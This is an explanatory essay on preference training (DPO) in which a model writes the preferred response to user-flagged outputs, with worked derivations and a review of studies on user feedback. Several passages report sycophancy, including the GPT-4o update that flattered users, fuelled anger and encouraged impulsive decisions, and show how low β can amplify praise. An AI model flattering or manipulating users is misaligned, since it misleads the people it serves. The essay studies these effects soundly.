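# Preference training where no human ever endorsed the chosen response

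## What preference training is, and what is missing when nobody approved the chosen response

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model. Developers take a prompt and two responses to it, and adjust the model so that one response becomes more likely relative to the other. In the textbook version, a person has read both responses and said which is better.

In one variant of the method, a person marks an output as bad with a label, a thumbs-down or a written complaint. A model then writes a replacement, and training favours it over the original even though nobody has approved the replacement.

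The flagged response is the output that a person marked as bad. Each training pair contains a chosen response and a rejected response, and training makes the chosen one more likely relative to the rejected one. These names are standard but a little misleading for this variant, since nobody chose the chosen response. The generator is the model that writes the chosen response, together with its instructions.

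Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether they can take ibuprofen with their blood pressure tablets, and it answers "Yes, that's fine." The user knows that ibuprofen can interfere with some of these drugs and clicks thumbs-down. A generator writes a new answer that mentions the risk and suggests asking a pharmacist. The new answer also opens by praising the question and is three paragraphs long. The click is evidence only about the old answer. The generator added the praise and the length, and nothing in the pair of answers distinguishes them from the warning.

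### From token probabilities to preference pairs

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, which depends on the prompt and on the tokens so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of these, as Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, set out:

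π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, y₁, y₂ and so on are its tokens, and π is the model. A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 has a probability of 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01. Real responses have hundreds of tokens, so their probabilities are tiny, and people work with natural logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. If each token of a 200-token response has probability 0.6, the response has a log-probability of about −102.

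A preference pair is a prompt, two responses and an order between them. To learn from the order, developers need some link between how good the responses are and how often people would prefer one to the other. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each response a reward r, a number for its quality, and turns the difference into a probability:

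P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

When two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. The better response's chance rises to 73% when its reward is higher by 1, 88% when it is higher by 2, and 98% when it is higher by 4. The worse response is still chosen sometimes, which allows for labelers who are careless or who disagree with each other.

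The probability that one response is preferred depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so rewards of 5 and 4 give 73%, and so do rewards of −5 and −6. Even a perfectly labelled pair therefore doesn't show whether the better response is any good. Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, in practice, the chosen answer is often just better than the alternatives shown, and sometimes every answer in the comparison is wrong.

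### The DPO loss

The older way to use such pairs is to fit a separate reward model to people's comparisons, then use reinforcement learning to make the language model score well on it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to replace these two steps with one, using a method now known as DPO.

Their idea was to let the language model's own probabilities stand in for the reward. DPO keeps a frozen copy of the model from before training, the reference model. The reward of a response is then a constant, β, times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the trained model and its probability under the reference model. (The full derivation adds a term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other.) Putting this reward into the Bradley-Terry formula and taking the negative logarithm gives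 the loss for one pair:

loss = −log σ( β log[π_θ(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x)] − β log[π_θ(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x)] )

The chosen response is y_c and the rejected response is y_r. The model in training is π_θ, where θ stands for its adjustable parameters, and π_ref is the reference model. Training changes θ to lower the average of this loss over all the pairs.

Take the ibuprofen pair, with made-up numbers and β = 0.1. The reference model gives the flagged "Yes, that's fine" a log-probability of −6 and gives the three-paragraph replacement −120. When training begins, the trained model and the reference model are identical, so both ratios are 1, both logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.693. It would be 0.693 for any pair whatever. Some way into training, the replacement has risen to −105 and the flagged answer has fallen to −16. The arithmetic is then:

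- chosen: 0.1 × (−105 + 120) = 1.5
- rejected: 0.1 × (−16 + 6) = −1.0
- difference: 1.5 + 1.0 = 2.5
- loss: −log σ(2.5) = −log 0.924 = 0.079

The long answer is still far less probable than the short one, as any particular long text will be. That doesn't affect the loss, which compares each response's probability with its own starting value.

The example also shows that smaller values of β allow larger departures from the reference model. The two log-probabilities moved 25 units apart to bring the loss down to 0.079. At β = 0.5, 5 units would have been enough, and at β = 0.05 it would have taken 50. Rafailov and colleagues tried values from 0.05 to 5 in one experiment. Thinking Machines' guide *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)* recommends starting at 0.1.

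Each pair also has a weight, which shrinks as the model gets the order right. In the example, the weight falls from 0.5 to about 0.08. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without this weighting.

In the procedure that Rafailov and colleagues describe, the reference model writes two answers and human labelers compare them, so the loss measures how well the trained model predicts those people's preferences. The calculation is the same when the pair is a flagged response and a generated replacement, because the formula doesn't include the source of the ranking. But the 92% in the example no longer estimates what any person prefers, because it rests on the developer's assumption that the replacement is better.

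### What counts as endorsement

Endorsement here means a person's judgment that a particular response is good, expressed by writing, picking, editing or approving it. Endorsement can be stronger or weaker.

Someone who writes a response endorses all of it, at least in principle, because they chose every sentence. Someone who edits a model's draft endorses it less strongly, because editors fix what bothers them and leave the rest. For example, an editor can easily correct a drug dose and leave a flattering opening in place.

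Picking the better of two responses is usually an even weaker endorsement, because the winner only had to beat the loser. In *Negating Negatives*, Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024) ran automatic scorers over a well-known set of human comparisons. The responses people had preferred were only marginally more harmless than the ones they had passed over, and a worrying share of the preferred ones were toxic. The scorers make mistakes too, but the finding is a reason not to treat a human pick as proof that a response is good.

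A person may also approve a sample. If a reviewer reads 200 of 20,000 replacements and finds them good, that is useful evidence about the other 19,800, but nobody has endorsed any of those individually.

With the least human involvement, a person writes only the principles and a model applies them. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used about ten such principles as the human oversight for training a model to be harmless, but they kept human labels for helpfulness.

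One could fairly object that principles are also a form of endorsement, though an indirect one. Whoever writes "remove anything dangerous" has approved in advance every response that fits. Bai and colleagues strengthen this objection by arguing that no one can take in the collective effect of the tens of thousands of labels typically used in training on human feedback, whereas anyone can read and dispute a short list of principles. On that view, a principle might be a better kind of approval than a label. In their own test, crowdworkers also preferred the resulting model to models trained on earlier human labels for harmfulness.

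Someone who writes a principle approves the rule, not its application. Bai and colleagues write that their method distils "LM interpretations" of the principles, and unapproved content enters through those interpretations. If a generator is given the principle "mention relevant drug interactions", the ibuprofen replacement would satisfy it, but so would a version half as long, one without the praise, or one alarming enough to make the reader stop taking the tablets. Which of these the generator writes depends on its habits, meaning regular features of its outputs, such as a tone, an opinion or a length, that no flag concerned.

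The reply seems right here because the question is about habits. Principles narrow the range of possible chosen responses, and a careful list might narrow it a good deal, but they don't ensure that a person has read the response. The crowdworkers did endorse the finished model's answers, but not the text it had learned from.

### Who supplies each half of the pair

Pairing a flagged response with a generated replacement is one of several ways to build a preference pair. The table compares this method with ordinary human comparisons, pairs labelled wholly by AI, and self-play fine-tuning (SPIN). In the table, a judge is a model that scores or compares responses.

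| Arrangement | Chosen response | Rejected response | What decides the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary human comparisons | The model answer a person preferred | The model answer that person passed over | A person who read both |
| Human flags with generated chosen responses | A generator's replacement | The model answer a person flagged | The developer's recipe |
| All-AI labelling | The model answer a judge rated higher | The model answer a judge rated lower | The judge |
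| SPIN | A response from a human-written dataset | The model's own fresh answer | The developer's recipe |

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduces SPIN, which starts with a dataset of prompts and good responses. The model answers the same prompts and is trained to prefer the dataset's response to its own, using a loss of the same form as DPO's. The process then repeats with the improved model. This is nearly the reverse of training on flags, because somebody endorsed the chosen response but nobody said anything was wrong with the rejected one.

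That gives SPIN a fixed target. Chen and colleagues prove, under stated assumptions, that training stops changing the model only when its distribution of responses matches the dataset's. In practice, there was less human endorsement than the description suggests, because the dataset in their main experiment, UltraChat200k, consists of dialogues generated with OpenAI's models. SPIN still raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on six benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16.

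When AI does all the labelling, no person judges either response in a pair, and this has become common. Lambert reports that most of the popular datasets for this kind of training now use a strong model to select the chosen response. For two open models from 2025, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, the developers took chosen responses from a 32-billion-parameter model and rejected ones from a model about fifty times smaller. Training on flags also lacks human approval of the chosen response, but it differs in that a person did judge the rejected one. A developer can therefore truthfully describe such a dataset as built from human feedback, and a reader may wrongly assume that people approved the chosen responses when they only flagged the rejected ones.

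Picking the chosen response by a fixed rule has its own drawback, which *DCRM* (Huang and Goyal, 2025) measured. Huang and Goyal trained two small models on pairs of answers to 60,000 prompts, one from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. In one version, the stronger model's answer was always the chosen response. In the other, a reward model picked the chosen response, and it picked the weaker model's answer in roughly three pairs out of ten.

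Models trained with the fixed order scored below their starting points on six of eight measures, while those trained on the same pairs of answers with the reward model's order improved on all eight. For example, the smaller model's win rate against GPT-4 on the AlpacaEval benchmark was 15.3% before training, 8.2% after training with the fixed order, and 21.6% after training with the reward model's order.

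Pairs built from flags start from a better position than that, because a person did judge the rejected response to be bad. SPIN's results also show that training can still work when the order is fixed. But assuming that the replacement beats the original in every pair can clearly make the results much worse when this is wrong for a sizeable minority of pairs.

### Why developers use flags anyway

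The main reason for training without an approved response is money. Lambert observes that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Flagging a response is easier still, since it takes one click from a user who was already reading it. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes paired preferences as scarce and expensive to collect, and single good-or-bad labels as more abundant, cheaper and faster to collect. Duan and colleagues add that people recognise bad responses more readily than good ones.

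Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human comparison costs $1 or more, and sometimes above $10, while a judgment from an AI model costs less than a cent. At those rates, 50,000 human comparisons cost between $50,000 and $500,000, and 50,000 AI judgments cost under $500. Generating a replacement response also takes a single model call, so 50,000 replacements should cost closer to the AI judgments than to the human comparisons. Having experts write 50,000 good answers would presumably cost more than any of these.

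Flags alone make poor training data. If training only lowers the probability of flagged responses, Duan and colleagues warn, the model unlearns so much that it becomes useless. Each flagged response therefore needs to be paired with a preferred one, which a model can easily generate. Their method, D2O, uses new answers from the model being trained, so the flagged response is the only human signal.

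Using chosen responses that nobody approved isn't obviously a mistake. Lambert judges that language models became better than people at writing answers within a year or two of the early chatbots, and a good model may well write a better reply about ibuprofen than a hurried contractor would. But the developer doesn't know which of the chosen responses are excellent, or what else they have in common.

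Anyone who runs or evaluates this kind of training therefore needs to know what it aims at when people supplied only the rejected half of each pair. They also need to know whether it amplifies habits that nobody flagged or approved, and what happens when the developer repeats it on the new model's outputs.

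## Collecting flags: what a "bad" label does and does not say

A flag marks one response to one prompt as bad. When the user clicks thumbs-down on "Yes, that's fine", the developer learns that the answer displeased that person. The answer might have needed a warning or an explanation. The user might have wanted the name of another painkiller, or have hit the wrong button. Each of these calls for a different replacement, and the click is consistent with all of them.

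### Kinds of flag

Developers work with four main kinds of flag, which differ in how much of the reason comes attached.

| Flag | Who gives it | What the developer learns | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm label | An annotator | The response is unsafe | A safe but useless answer passes |
| Thumbs-down | A user | Something displeased this user | The reason is missing |
| Written complaint | A user | Often the fault, sometimes the remedy | The remedy may suit only this user |
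| Repeated request | A user | The first answer may have fallen short | The user may have liked it and wanted more |

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured how much a reason helps a model fix a bad answer. They took a strong model's answers to difficult prompts, mostly about programming, maths and logic, and had another model insert one mistake into each. In one example, a database command that should delete inactive accounts is missing the condition that limits it to those accounts, so it deletes every account. Two models then tried to improve the damaged answers with different amounts of help, and a judge checked whether the mistake was gone.

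| Help given | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B (smaller) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% fixed | 49.2% fixed |
| "There is a problem" | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

For both models, saying only that something was wrong produced about a third of the gain from a full correction. A thumbs-down therefore helps a generator, but much less than a written complaint does. The setting probably overstates the value of a thumbs-down, because each answer had a single planted error with a definite fix, and problems of tone or relevance usually have neither a single error nor a definite fix.

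A further difficulty with written complaints and repeated requests is that someone has to find them in the chat logs. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, hand-labelled 109 conversations and then asked GPT-4o-mini to pick out the messages that contained feedback. Only 61.1% of the messages it picked contained feedback, and it found only 35.9% of all the messages that did. A developer who relied on this detector would treat many ordinary messages as flags and miss most of the real ones.

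### Most responses get no verdict

The best-known public source of such logs is WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations between ChatGPT and people who got free access in return for sharing them. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in WildChat's multi-turn conversations. Opening requests made up 27.07% of the messages, and requests for something new another 40.40%. In 26.51%, the user tried the same task again and gave some feedback, such as a correction or an added detail. In 4.77%, the user tried again without giving feedback, and in 1.25%, the user praised the response.

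Suppose 100 user messages each get one response. About 31 of those responses lead to a re-attempt and about one leads to praise. Another 40 are followed by a new request, and 27 end their conversations. So users give no verdict on roughly two thirds of the responses, and conversations with only one exchange would raise that share.

An unflagged answer may be good or bad. Jin and colleagues point out that satisfied users often just leave, which would explain why praise is so rare, but users who have given up also leave, and others never notice the error. The user in the ibuprofen example flagged the answer because they already knew about the interaction. Someone who didn't know would have taken the tablets without flagging the answer, so the people whom a wrong answer can hurt most are often the least likely to flag it.

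Even the 26.51% figure is less reliable than it looks, because GPT-4o's instructions had it compare two of the user's messages without the response between them. In one published example of a "re-attempt with feedback", the user first asks what wearing a hood means in a fictional world, then asks how the different social classes there see it. That looks like an ordinary follow-up from someone interested in the first answer. If a developer treats it as a flag, training will make the model less likely to give a response that nobody disliked.

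The count also depends heavily on how feedback is defined. GPT-4o labelled about 45% of follow-up messages in WildChat as feedback on the previous response. Liu and colleagues read 34 WildChat conversations themselves and found feedback in about 90% of follow-ups. Anyone who inherits a dataset of "user flags" from logs should therefore ask for the labelling instructions and read a few dozen examples before trusting the total.

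### What users thought but didn't write

Asking people during the conversation is a more direct way to find out what they think of a response. For *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,058 people online to do two tasks of their choice with a chatbot running on one of 20 models. As they chatted, the participants privately noted why they sent each message and how they reacted to each reply. They wrote 10,174 notes across 2,155 conversations.

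Most of the reactions (72.2%) were plain approval, so the absence of a flag is some evidence that a response was acceptable, at least among paid volunteers using recent models. But dissatisfaction appeared 1,000 times in the notes and 450 times in the messages from the same conversations. Users mostly kept building on the task, whatever they had privately thought of the last reply. A developer who treated every unflagged response in these conversations as a good example would have included hundreds that had disappointed someone.

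The complaints in the notes were about the content's relevance (11.9% of all reactions), its presentation (6.4%), and whether it covered too much or too little (6.1%). A generator would have to identify which of these applied to write a sensible replacement. Could a strong model do that from the conversation?

*ThoughtTrace* gave three leading models the conversation so far, along with the user's next message if there was one, and asked them to infer the user's reaction. A judge scored each guess against the user's own note, from 1 for no overlap to 5 for full coverage. The average was 2.54, between minimal and partial overlap, and the best model scored 2.87. In some failures, the model made up a reaction the user hadn't had.

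That score covers every reaction, including the many approving ones, so it isn't a clean measure of how well models diagnose dissatisfaction. Taking notes may also have made participants more critical than usual, as the *ThoughtTrace* team acknowledge. Still, the models often guessed wrong even though they had more information than a thumbs-down provides. People struggle with a similar task. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a commentary on a study of ChatGPT use, reports that annotators judging the quality of interactions barely agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.13, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

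### Whose complaint is it?

Two users can read the same response and reasonably disagree about it. Jin and colleagues had a model infer what 5,000 WildChat users liked from their chat histories. About half preferred expansive answers, and 36% preferred concise ones. About 60% wanted expert-level content, while 24% wanted beginner-level content. Whether a long technical answer gets flagged therefore depends partly on who receives it.

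Training applies a flag to everyone, even when the complaint reflects one user's preference. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. The complaint is clear and easy to act on, but it would be a mistake to teach the model that all pasta recipes should be vegan. The researchers had a model select the real feedback that should apply to every future user with the same question, and it kept 47.9%. A human checker agreed with 86.1% of a sample of its decisions. On that estimate, about half of the negative feedback in ordinary chats belongs in a personal profile rather than in general training data.

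Filtering can't add the views of people who never click or complain. *Constraining Participation* (2024), a study of the feedback features in chatbot interfaces, argues that companies should put less effort into fitting outputs to individual users' preferences and more into discussing with affected groups what the systems are for. That is much more work than cleaning a dataset, but it is a way to include the missing views.

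### Are "bad" labels more reliable than "good" ones?

If flags were more trustworthy than approvals, that would be a strong argument for building a method on them. Duan and colleagues claim that they are for harmful content, and they begin by describing how poor the approvals are.

HH and PKU-SafeRLHF are both collections of human comparisons. HH is Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. PKU-SafeRLHF is larger, and its annotators also marked each response as safe or unsafe. A harm classifier labelled 33.88% of the human-preferred responses in HH as toxic, and 8.03% of those in PKU-SafeRLHF. When GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair, it chose the human-preferred one only 34.49% of the time in HH and 47.60% in PKU-SafeRLHF.

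Part of the reason is that annotators often had no good response to pick. Both responses were unsafe in 47.08% of the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs. Both were safe in another 15.68%, so the losing response isn't necessarily bad either. Duan and colleagues therefore took their negative examples from the responses marked unsafe, which is closer to what a flag means.

They argue that these negative labels are better because people recognise bad responses more readily, which they attribute to negativity bias. But someone who is quick to see faults may also see faults that aren't there, so this doesn't show that the labels are more accurate. A better argument for the same conclusion is that one dangerous sentence is enough to make a response unsafe, so an annotator can be right to reject a response after reading a single paragraph but has to check all of it before approving it.

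The direct evidence for the labels is weaker. Duan and colleagues ran the same harm classifier on the responses that annotators had marked unsafe, and it classified only 46.65% of them as harmful, compared with 40.71% of the dataset as a whole. They take the difference as support for the labels. But anyone who trusts the classifier enough to conclude that the preferred responses are noisy must also accept that more than half of the negative labels are wrong. If the classifier isn't that reliable, the case against the preferred responses is much weaker.

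The classifier's figures are also hard to reconcile. If 8.03% of the preferred half is harmful, about 73% of the other half would have to be harmful for the total to reach 40.71%, yet the figure for responses marked unsafe is 46.65%. The figures may come from different samples. Duan and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not analyse noise in the negative labels, and they rely instead on how well models did after training on them. The claim is plausible for clear cases of harm, but nobody has yet shown it by checking the labels.

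### Flags and praise from ordinary users

Liu and colleagues found that the prompts behind responses users praised were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen prompts, both in WildChat and in LMSYS, a collection of chats from people who were mostly testing models. When they read the examples, they saw users praising a model for going along with requests it should have refused. The pattern was weaker for negative feedback. Refusals made up under 3% of responses and were about as common before complaints as before praise, so users don't seem to be complaining mainly about refusals.

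Liu and colleagues tested whether negative feedback points to the places where a model needs work. They trained two small models on GPT-4o-mini's answers to two sets of prompts, one that had drawn negative feedback in the original chats and one that was random. On WildBench, a benchmark of long and complex requests, the random prompts gave higher scores in all four comparisons, although most of the gaps were tiny. On the simpler MT-Bench, the flagged prompts helped one model and hurt the other.

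This is discouraging, but the test was imprecise. An automatic detector supplied the flags, and if complaints are as common in WildChat as in the hand-labelled sample, many of the "random" prompts had drawn complaints too.

The same study found that using the content of a complaint often seemed to make a new answer worse. A reward model compared answers written with the complaint against answers written without it. Those written with the complaint won 48% of the time when the reward model was also given the complaint, and 19% of the time when it wasn't.

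Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that the judges are at fault. In their planted-error experiment, they looked at the cases where Gemini fixed the mistake only after being told how. When asked which answer was better, a stronger Gemini model chose the corrected one just 54.6% of the time. It did so 34% of the time on real conversations, but the automatic check for whether an answer had fixed the problem agreed poorly with a human annotator there (a kappa of 0.24), so the planted errors are better evidence that a judge can make useful feedback look worthless. Even so, Jin and colleagues, who are enthusiastic about learning from users, call such data noisy, and their training on rewrites gained little until they filtered the pairs.

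### What happened when thumbs data went into GPT-4o

Approval can fail on a much larger scale. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, alongside changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also notes that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable answers. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier,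 blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

The checks before release relied partly on approval as well. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model, and OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process, and it launched the model based on the users' reactions, a decision it later called wrong.

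Here people did approve the responses, which doesn't happen in training on flags, and their approval helped make the model worse. People can sincerely endorse an answer because it agrees with them, so human endorsement of the chosen response would not fully solve the problems of this kind of training.

A developer who keeps the thumbs-down clicks and discards the thumbs-up ones could still teach a model to flatter. OpenAI writes that "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong," but the user may have clicked it because the answer was true and unwelcome. Someone who asks whether to quit their job for a weak business idea may well flag a frank answer. A generator given only the information that the user was unhappy could then write a more encouraging answer, and training on that pair would teach the model to flatter. OpenAI's account doesn't separate the effects of the two buttons, or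 the effects of the clicks from those of the other changes, so how much the thumbs-down data contributed is unknown.

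## Calculating what the training aims at

Before training, a developer can calculate DPO's target distribution, which is the distribution over responses that would give the lowest training loss with unlimited data and training. Real runs stop short of it, but it shows which way training pushes the model and how much of that push comes from people's flags.

### Deriving the target distribution

For a single prompt, the generator writes response y with probability g(y), and the rejected response in a pair is y with probability μ(y). We assume for now that the generator is not given the flagged response, so the two responses in a pair are independent.

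Now pick any two responses, a and b. A pair with a chosen and b rejected turns up with probability g(a)μ(b), and the reverse pair turns up with probability g(b)μ(a). Among the pairs made of these two responses, a is therefore the chosen one in this share of cases:

share = g(a)μ(b) / [g(a)μ(b) + g(b)μ(a)]

Dividing the top and bottom by g(a)μ(b) gives the same form as the Bradley-Terry model:

share = σ( log[g(a)/μ(a)] − log[g(b)/μ(b)] )

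The data look as if someone had compared the two responses, with log[g(y)/μ(y)] as the reward, although nobody compared them.

DPO's loss is the usual one for predicting an outcome with two possibilities, and it is lowest when the predicted probability equals the true share. DPO's prediction is σ( β log[π(a)/π_ref(a)] − β log[π(b)/π_ref(b)] ). This equals the true share for every a and b if, for every response y,

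β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] = log[g(y)/μ(y)] + a constant

Solving for π gives the target distribution, π*:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × [g(y)/μ(y)]^(1/β)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". To get actual probabilities, calculate the right-hand side for each response and divide by the total.

A response gains weight if the generator writes it more often than it appears among the rejected responses, and a smaller β makes the gain larger. If the generator writes a response twice as often, its weight doubles at β = 1 but grows 1,024-fold at β = 0.1, because the ratio is raised to the power 1/β. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers usually set β between 0.03 and 0.1, which gives exponents between 10 and 33.

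### DPO as a classifier

Statisticians call g(y)/μ(y) a density ratio. A standard way to estimate one is to train a classifier to tell samples from the two sources apart, because the best classifier's output depends only on the ratio. DPO does the same with the language model as the classifier. The model learns to tell replacements from flagged responses, and it can use any feature that helps.

Several groups have reached this result in different ways. Pan and colleagues prove the formula by differentiating the loss, again assuming that the two halves of each pair are independent. Their proof doesn't assume that human preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model.

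In *RLVF*, Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) had used Bayes' rule to derive a special case in which the reference model writes the rejected responses. They checked it on a toy problem with 100 possible actions. The chosen actions came from a policy centred on action 70, and the rejected ones from a policy centred on action 40. After fitting 100 million pairs, they recovered exactly the reward the derivation predicts.

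*Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2025) states the result in terms of odds. At the optimum, the model's odds of writing a rather than b equal the reference model's odds multiplied by the data odds to the power 1/β, where the data odds are the odds that a is the chosen response in a pair of a and b. Substituting g(a)μ(b) / [g(b)μ(a)] for the data odds gives the formula above. The paper also proves that a family of losses has the same optimum as DPO, so switching to another loss in that family wouldn't change what the training aims at.

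*On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes preference training slightly differently, as imitation of whatever produced the chosen responses. The formula agrees when the rejected responses come from the reference model and β = 1, since π_ref then cancels and leaves g. The paper's main proposition also assumes β = 1. At the values of β that developers normally use, the target goes beyond imitation and exaggerates the differences between the generator and the reference model.

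### When the chosen responses are fresh samples from the model

Suppose the model being trained also writes the chosen responses, as in D2O, the method of Duan and colleagues. Then g = π_ref. The rejected responses are the model's own answers that people flagged. If people flag response y with probability f(y) whenever they see it, then μ(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × f(y). The model's own probabilities cancel in the ratio, which leaves:

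π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × f(y)^(−1/β)

Responses that people flag often become rarer, and responses that people flag equally often keep their old proportions.

Suppose the model has only three possible answers to the ibuprofen question. Answer A is the harmful "Yes, that's fine", B is a plain warning, and C is the same warning preceded by praise for the question. People flag A half the time. They flag B and C 5% of the time each, because the praise doesn't affect whether they flag an answer.

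| Answer | Model before training | Chance of a flag | Target at β = 1 | Target at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: harmful | 20% | 50% | 2.4% | almost 0% |
| B: plain warning | 50% | 5% | 61.0% | 62.5% |
| C: warning with praise | 30% | 5% | 36.6% | 37.5% |

At β = 1, the weights are 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for A, 0.5/0.05 = 10 for B and 0.3/0.05 = 6 for C. They add up to 16.4, so A's share is 0.4/16.4, or 2.4%. The ratio of B to C is 5 to 3 before training and at every value of β. C becomes more common only because it gains part of the share that A loses.

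Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, work backwards from a desired target. They use the same arrangement, with chosen responses from the reference model, and ask which rejected responses would lead DPO to that target. Solving their equation for the target gives the formula above. In a synthetic test, DPO's loss brought a small model closer to the intended target than four other losses did.

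DPO's target also differs from the distribution of answers that people leave unflagged. Higuchi and Suzuki (2025), in *Direct Density Ratio Optimization*, propose a method that targets the distribution of outputs people label as good. In the example, that distribution would still contain 11.6% harmful answers, because people let A pass half the time. DPO pushes A well below that. Higuchi and Suzuki also object that DPO relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which real preferences may not follow. Pairs with independent halves always fit that model, whatever people prefer, so the objection doesn't affect the calculation here. For the same reason, a good fit doesn't show that DPO has captured people's preferences.

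Fresh samples preserve a habit's old frequency only if people flag answers with and without it equally often. Suppose users enjoy the praise a little and flag C 4% of the time instead of 5%. At β = 1, C's target share rises only to 42%. At β = 0.1, it rises to 85%, because (5/4)^10 is about 9.3. People do slightly prefer the praise, but the low β amplifies a difference of one percentage point in flagging until most of the target's answers are flattering.

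### When a different generator writes the chosen responses

Now suppose the chosen responses come from a separate generator, such as another model or the same model with different instructions. This generator writes A 2% of the time, B 38% and C 60%. The flagged responses are the same as before.

| Answer | Model before training | Generator | Flagged responses | Target at β = 1 | Target at β = 0.5 | Target at β = 0.1 |
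|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: harmful | 20% | 2% | 71.4% | 0.2% | 0.001% | almost 0% |
| B: plain warning | 50% | 38% | 17.9% | 38.7% | 19.4% | 0.01% |
| C: warning with praise | 30% | 60% | 10.7% | 61.1% | 80.6% | 99.99% |

The harmful answer almost disappears, as the people who flagged it wanted. But the praise rises from 30% of answers to 61% at β = 1 and to nearly all of them at β = 0.1, even though people flagged B and C at the same rate.

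This comes from the makeup of the pairs. Among pairs with one B and one C, C is the chosen response 72% of the time because the generator is biased towards C. With fresh samples from the model, the figure would be exactly 50%. The 72% has the same effect on DPO training as it would if it came from a panel of people who liked praise.

The ratio g/μ is 2.63 times as large for C as for B. At β = 0.1, this factor is raised to the tenth power, which gives about 16,000. The model started with 0.6 Cs for every B, so the target has roughly 9,600 Cs for every B, compared with about 1.6 in the generator's own output.

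The same overshoot can happen with features that vary by degree, such as length. Suppose the model's answers average 200 words and the generator's average 230, both follow bell curves with the same spread, and flagged answers are as long as the model's usual ones. The target's average length is then 200 + 30/β words, which is 230 at β = 1, 260 at β = 0.5, and 500 at β = 0.1. No one wrote or approved 500-word answers, and if the spread is 50 words, the training data would contain almost none. The target is that long because the formula extends the trend from 200 to 230 words indefinitely.

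### Where the formula fails

If nobody ever flags B, it never appears in the rejected half, so f(B) = 0 and the formula divides by zero. The loss then has no lowest point, since making B more likely always reduces it a little further. If nobody flags B or C, training pushes the probability of A towards zero, but the pairs don't determine the balance between B and C, which depends instead on details of the training procedure.

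In real data, this problem affects nearly every individual response, because two long responses are almost never identical. The formula is therefore more useful for kinds of response, such as those that open with praise, than for exact texts. Pan and colleagues prove that DPO does not raise or lower the probability of a response that appears in neither half of the data, but their proof assumes that each response's probability relative to the reference model can change independently. In a neural network, responses share parameters, so training on one response changes the probabilities of others that never appeared in the data.

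A related failure occurs when the generator's responses and the rejected ones hardly overlap. If every replacement opens with praise and no flagged response does, the model can tell them apart by the opening alone and reduce the loss without learning anything about drug interactions. The reference model may also assign very low probability to the generator's style. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that DPO's implicit reward is undefined when the reference model gives a response zero probability, and poorly calibrated when the probability is small.

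The derivation also assumed that the generator doesn't see the flagged response. Many developers instead ask a model to revise that response, and then the overall frequencies of chosen and rejected responses no longer determine the target. Suppose a reviser turns a flagged A into B 70% of the time and into C the other 30%. It also turns half of the flagged Bs into Cs by adding praise, but never turns a C into a B by removing it. C is then the chosen response in every pair with one B and one C, so training pushes the model from B towards C without limit. Putting the overall frequencies into the formula would incorrectly give C a target share of 41% at β = 1.

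Revision can also help the developer. If the reviser never changed the opening, no pair would have one B and one C, so the pairs would contain no direct evidence for or against praise. The effect depends on which features the reviser changes, and in which direction. Stephan and colleagues' method has the model revise its own earlier answer, so the formula in their paper doesn't strictly apply to the data they train on.

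Kim and colleagues state their odds formula without requiring independent halves, but this doesn't solve the problem, because a language model's odds must be consistent with each other. Its odds of A over C always equal its odds of A over B multiplied by its odds of B over C. The odds in the data always have this property when the halves are independent, but may not when the pairs are revised. If they lack it, no model can match all of them at once.

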